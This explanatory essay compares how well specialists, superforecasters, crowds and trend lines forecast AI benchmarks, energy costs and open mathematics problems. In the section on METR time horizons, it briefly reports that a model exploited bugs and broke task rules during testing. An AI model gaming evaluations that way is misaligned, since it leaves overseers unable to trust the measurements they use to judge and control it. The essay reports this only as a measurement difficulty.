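The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, although FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that this record covered only short horizons. The tournament had four stages and, according to FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, was designed to encourage participants both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that would improve other people's forecasts.

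Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered 172 questions, many about the distant future. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the main results. Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as specialists answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median, or at about the 3rd percentile.

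FRI also scored two formulas. One said that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either.

The choice of questions partly explains why the formulas did so well. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten rare events a 5% chance and none of them occurs. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.0025, while a formula that always predicts 0% gets a perfect score of 0. The formula does better even if 5% was the right probability, though it would have done worse if one of the events had happened.

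The outcomes of the technology questions were more surprising. In the next table, the figures for the four AI questions are the probabilities each group gave to what happened, and the climate figures are median forecasts for 2024.

| Question | What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Much higher AI scores than expected | 21.4% | 9.3% |
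| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | Much higher AI scores than expected | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | Much higher AI scores than expected | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $7.50 per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air | 0.01 million tonnes a year | 0.60 million | 0.32 million |

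Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters on all six questions, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Greater knowledge should have made them more accurate in both fields, so a more likely explanation is that people who work on a technology, or study it closely, tend to be optimistic about it, and this optimism was closer to the truth in a field that was moving fast. The table is only weak evidence for this, because all four AI results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models.

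FRI had also hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. A reader therefore can't decide between two experts who disagree about the 2040s by checking who did better on questions that resolved in three years. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and should show whether people who were accurate in the short term are also accurate over somewhat longer periods.

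### Why a group does better than its members

The tournament's most useful result was that taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation compared with a typical individual. That would lift someone from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile, a much larger gain than anyone got from being a specialist or a superforecaster. FRI found weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the "no change" formula, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

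Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel. For the mean of a group's forecasts, m, and an outcome o, which is 1 or 0, the gain is exact:

(m − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − average of (pᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the group's mean forecast equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose three people give an event chances of 20%, 50% and 80%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. The variance of their forecasts is 0.06, so their mean forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25. A median follows a slightly different rule but benefits for the same reason.

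The formula also shows that averaging doesn't help when forecasters all give the same answer. If all three people had said 20%, the group would have been exactly as wrong as each of them. A group gains more from adding people who are wrong for different reasons. Adding more superforecasters would probably not have fixed their 2.3% forecast for Olympiad gold, because most of them seem to have held a similar view of how fast AI was moving.

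### A crowd that followed AI closely

Forecasters did much better on AI in a survey that the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran for 2025. It drew 421 people, mostly through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, analysed the results with the survey's organisers. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. As a group, the respondents were neither senior specialists nor generalists picked for accuracy.

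The survey opened around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, so some respondents saw higher starting scores than those in the table, such as o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath.

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
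| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

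Epoch AI counts four of the five benchmark forecasts as close. That is a little generous for OSWorld, where the median forecast rise was about three-quarters of the actual rise. For Cybench, it was a little over half. Still, a "no change" forecast would have been far off on every one of these benchmarks, whereas it was hard to beat in the tournament. How forecasters rank against formulas depends heavily on how fast the chosen quantities change.

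The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because early and late forecasts erred in opposite directions. The median among people who answered before o3 was about 30% too low, and among those who answered afterwards it was about 10% too high. A forecast based on a more detailed argument was less accurate. In May 2025 the Epoch AI researcher who later wrote up the results expected the best score to clearly exceed 50%, and thought even 75% was reasonable, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. But these levels did not neatly separate the problems AI could solve from those it couldn't.

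Respondents underestimated scores on Cybench for two reasons, judging by the explanations a few dozen of them gave. Some called the benchmark hard without extrapolating from its past scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on hacking tests for fear of scrutiny, so part of the error came from misjudging what companies would publish rather than how tractable the problems were.

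People did extend the trend for revenue, but their forecasts were still too low. Many assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, and it grew almost fivefold. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

Respondents could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained it, which is excellent calibration, although five outcomes are a small test even with hundreds of ranges. For revenue, 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

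The main reason to be cautious about the group's success is that its members expected fast progress and were forecasting a year in which progress was fast. They might have done poorly in a slow one. Within the group, though, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the rest and were, if anything, slightly less accurate. Nobody put the same questions to a panel of superforecasters, so the survey can't show whether following AI closely improved the forecasts. The survey's respondents also had to look only a year ahead and had just watched AI scores climb rapidly, whereas the tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed.

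### LEAP and the length of AI tasks

FRI has since set up a panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that puts the same questions to specialists and generalists every month. The surveys, known as LEAP, collect numerical forecasts of AI's abilities, adoption and effects, and the reasons behind them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, so many of them specialise in AI's effects more than in building it. The questions range from software benchmarks to the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

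One LEAP question is about AI models' time horizons, which have followed an unusually clear trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long skilled people take to do a range of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. When FRI asked about it between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts for the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

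A trend line would have given a higher answer, but how much higher depends on where it starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon. The next table applies them to the panel's starting point of 1.5 hours, assuming the 80% horizon doubles at the same rate.

| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Implied 80% horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 hours |
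| 2023 | 131 days | 5.8 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 10.9 hours |

Both expert panels' forecasts were just below the slowest of these trends. Superforecasters and specialists agreed almost perfectly, but in this case their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

Knowing the trend well did not fully prevent forecasting errors either. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who came third in the AI Digest survey, of the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026. The longest horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by the end of the year. She forecast 24 hours in case the faster recent pace continued. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which would be more than half of the rise she had forecast, measured on a logarithmic scale. By then she thought her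 forecast had been too low.

It is not yet clear how far off the LEAP panel will be. As of October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found no published 80% horizon for any frontier model newer than the Mythos preview. Newer values are missing because of measurement problems, not because progress has halted. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, though the results were consistent with an advance roughly in line with the trend. Later that month, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs and broke task rules so often that its horizon depended heavily on how the testers counted those attempts. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the models' research abilities as both rising quickly and getting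 harder to measure.

The trend itself seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. However, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but a straight trend line treats them as equal because both are tenfold increases.

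A trend's slope can also change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research.

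FRI does not seem to have published an overall accuracy score for LEAP. The nearest thing is one benchmark in FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. In late 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. The panel was too pessimistic, but the percentages exaggerate its error because the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had already solved three between them, although none had solved more than one.

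### Energy costs

The energy industry allows a cleaner comparison between experts and trend lines because its costs have been recorded for decades. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) examined six technologies for which specialists had already given probability ranges for future costs. It compared those ranges, and the forecasts that statistical models would have produced from data available in earlier years, with actual costs in 2019. All the forecasts were for ten years ahead or less.

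The models used two rules. Moore's law, in its general form, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law says that it falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles:

C = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

Here Q is the total amount ever produced, C₀ and Q₀ are the starting cost and total, and b measures how fast costs fall as Q grows. If each doubling of Q cuts costs by 20%, b is about 0.32, and a tenfold increase cuts costs by 52%. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, had already tested six such rules against the histories of 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts.

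The models forecast technology costs better than the specialists did. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, a climate research centre that took part, reports that the models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges were much more likely to contain the actual cost, and that their median forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. The specialists also gave narrower ranges than the models for 2030 costs, which suggests that they were overconfident.

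For five of the six technologies, costs fell faster than the median forecasts from both the specialists and the models based on historical data. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. They also warn against concluding that models always beat specialists, because six related technologies over one period are a small sample, and some of the specialists' ranges contained the actual cost.

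Specialists and trend lines can both miss by a wide margin, as they did with wind power. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, surveyed wind experts in 2015. By 2019–20, actual costs were below the low-cost case to which the experts had given a 10% chance. Over those five years, the cost of onshore wind power fell by 35–46% for each doubling of production, two to four times the long-run rate, so a forecast based on the old trend would also have been too pessimistic.

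These errors run in the opposite direction from those in the tournament, where everyone was too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. One plausible reason is that wind turbines had a long production history by 2015, whereas hardly anyone was running machines to capture carbon dioxide from the air in 2022, so forecasters had little data to extrapolate from. Data on hydrogen is also limited. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that equally defensible models of electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen, give quite different cost forecasts even when they assume the same rate of learning.

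Specialists can still contribute in such cases if forecasters ask them about what they know best. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026), Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation needs customising, rather than what it would cost. They then matched the answers to the learning rates of similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. The researchers already knew how those three had turned out, so the method still needs a test on a technology whose future is unknown.

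### When to use which

A trend line is the best starting point when people have measured the same quantity several times and nothing suggests that the forces behind it have changed. Specialists and superforecasters tend to do worse because they adjust the trend towards what feels plausible, as the LEAP panel seems to have done. When the forces do change, as they did with wind power and AI revenue, a person has to detect it because a formula can't. Specialists may be better placed to do that, but none of these comparisons shows that they do it reliably. For events that would break with the past, predicting "no change" works well over a few years but poorly over decades.

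When several people have made forecasts, using the median is nearly always a better choice than relying on one person's forecast, however well qualified that person is.

Most research problems have no trend line. Nobody can plot how close mathematicians were to proving a conjecture in each of the previous ten years. Researchers can sometimes build a measure that stands in for the problem, but then they are forecasting the measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) cites an estimate, based on other benchmark scores, that put the 80% time horizon of the best AI at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, nearly eight times what LEAP's experts had forecast for the end of the year. Naam compares this with figures from companies' own use of AI, which imply a horizon of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The companies' tasks are messier than METR's,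 and some may be impossible, so part of the gap may come from comparing different kinds of tasks. Still, a forecaster could predict the benchmark result to within an hour and badly misjudge when AI will be able to do the work.

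## Can mathematicians tell which open problems are about to fall?

Mathematics is one of the clearest tests of whether specialists can judge tractability, even though individual problems have no trend lines. Mathematicians state a problem exactly before anyone solves it, and others can check the solution. A growing number of solutions are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

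Even so, the test has some flaws. A problem listed as open may already have been solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and a team led by Google DeepMind ran an AI model on about 700 that a public database listed as open. The team found new solutions to four and forgotten solutions to nine more, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). A problem's wording can also be ambiguous. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an AI system that disproved a conjecture under one meaning of "density" and proved it under another, while a third version stayed open.

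### Rankings, polls and prizes

The German mathematician David Hilbert reportedly ranked three problems by difficulty in a lecture around 1919 and got the order backwards. He hoped to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis himself. He thought the youngest people in the room might live to see Fermat's Last Theorem proved, but that nobody there would see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental (not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients). Rodion Kuzmin published that proof in 1930, when Hilbert was still alive. Andrew Wiles finished proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis remained open until 2026.

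Constance Reid's biography *Hilbert* (1970) reports the story as a memory of Carl Ludwig Siegel, who heard the lecture as a student. Siegel later worked on the 2^√2 problem, and half a century of retelling may have sharpened the contrast. Even if the story is accurate, a random ranking of three problems would be exactly backwards one time in six. Hilbert's reasoning is more useful than his ranking. He was hopeful about the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had recently made a lot of progress on it, and that progress turned out to be a poor guide to how far away a proof was.

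William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, polled a larger group about a single problem, P versus NP, which is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In 2002, 61 of 100 respondents thought the answer was no, 9 thought it was yes, and most of the rest had no opinion. In 2019, 88% said no. Among respondents who picked a side in 2002, the share was already 87%, so the rise from 61% may not reflect growing confidence.

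Respondents agreed much less about timing. In 2002, 17 of the 100 expected somebody to settle the question before 2020, and they were wrong. The share expecting an answer before 2100 was 62% in 2002, 53% in 2012 and 66% in 2019. The problem was still open in late 2026, so most of these forecasts can't be scored yet, and even when they can, there will be only one outcome to score them against. The polls do show that specialists can largely agree on the answer to a question without agreeing on when anyone will prove it.

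Erdős offered cash prizes for solutions to open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom say the prizes reflected how important he thought a problem was, how difficult, or both. Most were small, but he offered $10,000 for a proof that some gaps between neighbouring primes are much larger than anyone had shown, and two groups found one in 2014. A $5,000 problem about evenly spaced numbers was still open in August 2026, as were many problems with smaller prizes. The prizes are hard to treat as forecasts, because a large prize could mean that a problem was important but not especially hard. A large prize may also attract the effort that solves the problem.

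### Ratings for unsolved problems

Epoch AI asked mathematicians for much more detailed judgments when it built FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved problems for testing AI. The set began with 14 problems in early 2026 and had 50 by the end of July. A computer program has to be able to check each answer, so most problems ask for a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial.

The contributors estimated how many mathematicians had seriously tried each problem, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the mathematician best placed to solve it would need to work full time to have a 50% chance of success. Those guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. According to a footnote in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the mathematicians generally warned that the time guesses were quite possibly "no better than noise", but Epoch AI thinks such a wide range must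 contain some information.

Each problem also has a rating for how significant a solution would be. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines the four ratings. A "moderately interesting" problem is at least ten years old and at least two teams have worked on it. A "solid result" would please a strong researcher in the area but get little attention outside it. A "major advance" would get the attention of people across a broad field, such as number theory, and a "breakthrough" would interest the typical mathematician in any field.

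Some of the problems may have no solution of the required kind. Epoch AI aimed for problems that contributors thought were at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated, but the contributors were often very unsure. Epoch AI later estimated that 10% to 40% of the problems were unsolvable.

The next table compares the ratings of two problems that people or AI have since solved, from Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* and *Inverse Galois*. The first concerns hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. The second asks for a polynomial whose symmetries form a group called M23.

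| Rating | Hypergraph problem | M23 problem |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | Moderately interesting | Major advance |
| Mathematicians who know it well | About 10 | About 100 |
| Mathematicians who have seriously tried it | 5–10 | 5–10 |
| Time an expert would need | 1–3 months | 3–12 months |
| Chance that it is solvable as stated | 95–99% | 95–99% |

The hypergraph problem was solved first. Will Brian, who contributed it, had posed it with Paul Larson in 2019, and they had tried several times to solve it without success. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two AI enthusiasts in their early twenties, got a solution from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Brian said he had wondered about the same approach but that it had seemed hard to work out.

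Three more solutions followed in the summer. In July David Turturean, using mainly GPT-5.6 Pro, solved a number theory problem rated "solid result". In August a researcher at Anthropic reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, and credited three people and Anthropic's model Claude. The same month, *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*, by Huang, Jackson and colleagues, gave a polynomial for M23. That team had also used AI, and one member said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and machine reasoning. Epoch AI first credited the M23 solution to humans, and in September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI.

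The problem with the shorter time guess was solved before M23, but a coin toss would have predicted that order half the time. The time guesses also seem inconsistent with the other ratings. If five mathematicians had each made an attempt with a 50% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded 97% of the time. Real attempts are shorter than this assumes and often fail for the same reason, so five failures are less surprising than the 97% figure suggests. Still, someone who knows that several specialists have failed should probably guess longer than a few months.

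M23 also shows that base rates can mislead. It belongs to a family of 26 exceptional groups, and mathematicians found polynomials for the other 25 between 1984 and 1989. Every attempt on M23 then failed for nearly four decades, as Jackson (2026) recalls in *Every sporadic simple group is a Galois group over Q*, though anyone extrapolating in 1989 would have expected success within a year or so. Mathematicians had solved the easier cases first, so their success rate on those 25 was weak evidence about the last one.

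Epoch AI has removed five problems from the set. It dropped two in July because their checking programs could miss correct solutions. One of these, finding an algorithm to recognise knots that a single crossing change would untie, had been its example of a breakthrough. In September it dropped a third because it was no longer confident that a small enough answer existed. It removed the other two, including the hypergraph problem, because it decided they were not notable enough.

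AI had already solved both problems that were dropped as too minor. Perhaps their contributors had overrated them, and AI tends to solve overrated problems first. But a problem can also look less important once somebody has solved it easily. Epoch AI had wanted to prevent this by recording the ratings in advance. Brian's forecast held up well. He had predicted a publishable result that would probably raise new questions, and after seeing the solution he planned to write it up and investigate why it worked. If judges remove solved problems for being too easy, the remaining ones will make mathematicians look better at spotting hard problems than they are.

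### Sixty-eight problems chosen as hard

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs the database of Erdős problems, made a simpler forecast in August 2026. For a second Epoch AI test set, FrontierMath Erdős, he went through the 652 problems still open and picked those that seemed most difficult and interesting, requiring that a solution to any of them be worth a paper in a high-level journal. He chose 65 problems, split into 68 conjectures, including many with large prizes and many with none. By his rough count, AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

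Epoch AI gave five AI models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and required a proof or disproof in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more.

| Erdős problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
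| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide the sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Graphs that must contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Growth rates in graphs that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

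Problem 1 dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest of Erdős's problems still open. Problem 74 was solved with elementary arguments, and the six solutions seem to contain three different ones. Bloom had expected that solutions to his chosen problems would very probably need important new ideas, though he allowed that a few might be surprisingly simple.

The repeated attempts show that the problems differed in difficulty for this model. Astra solved two of them every time, while all 172 completed attempts on 56 others failed. Someone could have tried to predict which problems Astra would find easier, but nobody had. Bloom chose problems that looked hard and did not rank them.

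On 1 September, Epoch AI concluded in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that AI breakthroughs on problems like these were "real but still fairly uncommon". By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems, a quarter of the list, had been solved in under three months, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

This doesn't prove that Bloom chose badly, because his list should be compared with the 587 open problems he didn't choose. If half of those were solved in the same period, his list was harder than average. The 17 solutions are also not independent tests. Seven of his problems concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, and Bloom notes that one insight could conceivably settle all seven.

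### When most experts believed the wrong answer

Mathematicians also forecast how open questions will be resolved, and in May 2026 AI proved one of those forecasts wrong. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that a suitable grid is essentially the best arrangement, which would mean that the maximum number of pairs grows barely faster than n. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians generally believed him. On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found a counterexample, using ideas from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to one of the field's top journals without hesitation.

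A wrong belief about the answer can make a problem look harder than it is, because people spend their time trying to prove something false. It also affects which problems they consider worth posing. FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection by Epoch AI, excludes any problem that asks for a counterexample to a conjecture mathematicians generally believe. The rule is reasonable, because searching for something that doesn't exist reveals nothing about AI, but it would have excluded the unit distance problem.

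Erdős was also wrong about which way problems 1 and 74 would be resolved. These are two of the first five solutions from Bloom's list, but they are weak evidence that expert opinion is unreliable, because the sample is tiny and AI may be better at finding counterexamples than at proving general statements. If so, the conjectures it settles first will include an unusually large share of false ones.

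Mathematicians improved on the counterexample within weeks, and a group of four that included Bloom used related techniques to disprove a version of another famous Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. The new idea had suddenly made these problems more tractable, and a forecaster could not have predicted this without foreseeing the unit distance result.

### The Riemann hypothesis

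The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In 2025 the median expert on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that a quarter of them gave a probability of 30% or less for 2040, and another quarter gave 81% or more. The panel's superforecasters gave almost the same probability as the experts for 2030.

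One superforecaster, Dan Mayland, gave quite different probabilities: 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the biggest influence on his forecast was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype, and he gave it more weight than most of the panel seems to have done. Hassabis turned out to be close on the date, although other companies solved one first.

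In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. A staff member who was not a mathematician had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude first tried 650 ideas without success, then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself.

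Anthropic said it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medalist, praised the result but saw "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the hypothesis. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would not have been enough, because there could still be infinitely many exceptions that make up 0% of the total.

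On 20 November Levent Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had checked the August paper, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it the next day, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, November 2026) then confirmed a 76,000-line version.

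Maynard's statement was about a particular route, so a proof by a different route would not make him wrong. The verdict that the hypothesis was no closer to being proved is harder to defend. It may have been true of the mathematics, but an AI had just produced a new idea about a subject that specialists had studied for over a century, which was evidence about what it might do next. People discounted this partial progress in August 2026, three months before the proof. Hilbert had made the opposite error on the same problem when he took partial progress as a sign that a proof was near, and he was off by about a century.

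The LEAP forecasts look too cautious, but they will almost certainly score well. Under the panel's rules, a problem is solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which can't happen until at least two years after publication. The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no", even though the proof appeared in 2026. That would give the median expert's 10% forecast a Brier score of 0.01 (lower is better) and Mayland's 2%, which he based on this rule, a score of 0.0004. If the question had been whether a proof would exist by then, as most readers thought it was, the scores would have been 0.81 and 0.96.

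For 2030, Mayland's 40% should prove more accurate than the panel's 20% if the institute acts in time. The institute took seven years from publication to recognise Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before 2026. A similar delay would make the 2030 question resolve as "no" too.

Forecasters on Metaculus faced a similar difficulty. The median forecast for *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, from only 17 people. To count, an AI must work on its own and a journal must publish the proof. The Riemann proof may not count because of Alpöge's guidance. Another Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, omits the word "independently" and had a median of 40% from 223 forecasters.

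### A sphere nobody was sure about

Two weeks after the Riemann proof, an internal OpenAI model disproved the last open version of the Poincaré conjecture. Perelman had shown that any three-dimensional space with certain basic features of a sphere is a sphere. The smooth four-dimensional version says that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) describes six papers dated 4 December in which the model constructed "exotic" spheres that match continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean.

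In this case, experts had not taken a firm position on whether the conjecture was true. For decades, topologists had proposed candidate exotic spheres, and other topologists had kept proving that the candidates were ordinary. Despite these failures, Epoch AI found so little agreement either way that it included the problem of disproving the conjecture in FrontierMath: Open Problems, knowing that the task might be impossible. A forecaster who had said 50% would have earned a mediocre score on this question, but probably no one knew enough to justify a much more confident forecast.

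The two results also test a forecast by Dan Romik, a mathematician who helped Epoch AI choose its problems. In July 2026 he predicted that AI would prove at least one genuinely dramatic new result within a year, which it did within four months. He also expected AI's breakthroughs over that year to be fairly short proofs, mostly of counterexamples or rare objects. The exotic spheres fit the second part of that description, but the Riemann hypothesis does not, because it is a statement about every one of infinitely many zeros. (The 17 million lines of Lean are a poor measure of length. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to build up a deep theorem from scratch.)

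### Did they misjudge the problems or the tool?

A mathematician who thought in 2025 that the Riemann hypothesis was decades away may have underestimated AI but correctly judged how long people would have taken without it.

The hypergraph problem offers the clearest evidence for this explanation. After GPT-5.4 Pro solved it, Epoch AI ran other models on it four times each. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded twice, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded once. The slightly older GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 never did. Within one generation of models, the problem went from out of reach to fairly easy. A contributor had guessed that an expert would need one to three months to solve it, but that guess was not meant to forecast when models could.

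In *New Hadamard matrices*, Ion Nechita, who works on such matrices, suggests something similar about the Hadamard solution. His rough guess is that it took new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computing power and software that kept the model working until it found an exact answer. Before language models, he says, mathematics was mostly about new ideas.

The unit distance problem suggests the opposite. The deep theorems behind the counterexample already existed, and once mathematicians had seen it they could simplify and extend it. Specialists could have found it years earlier if more of them had doubted the conjecture and known the right part of number theory. AI exposed their misjudgment of the problem. Problem 74, which has an elementary solution, looks like another such misjudgment. Hilbert also badly misjudged two of his three problems, the Riemann hypothesis and 2^√2, long before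 AI existed.

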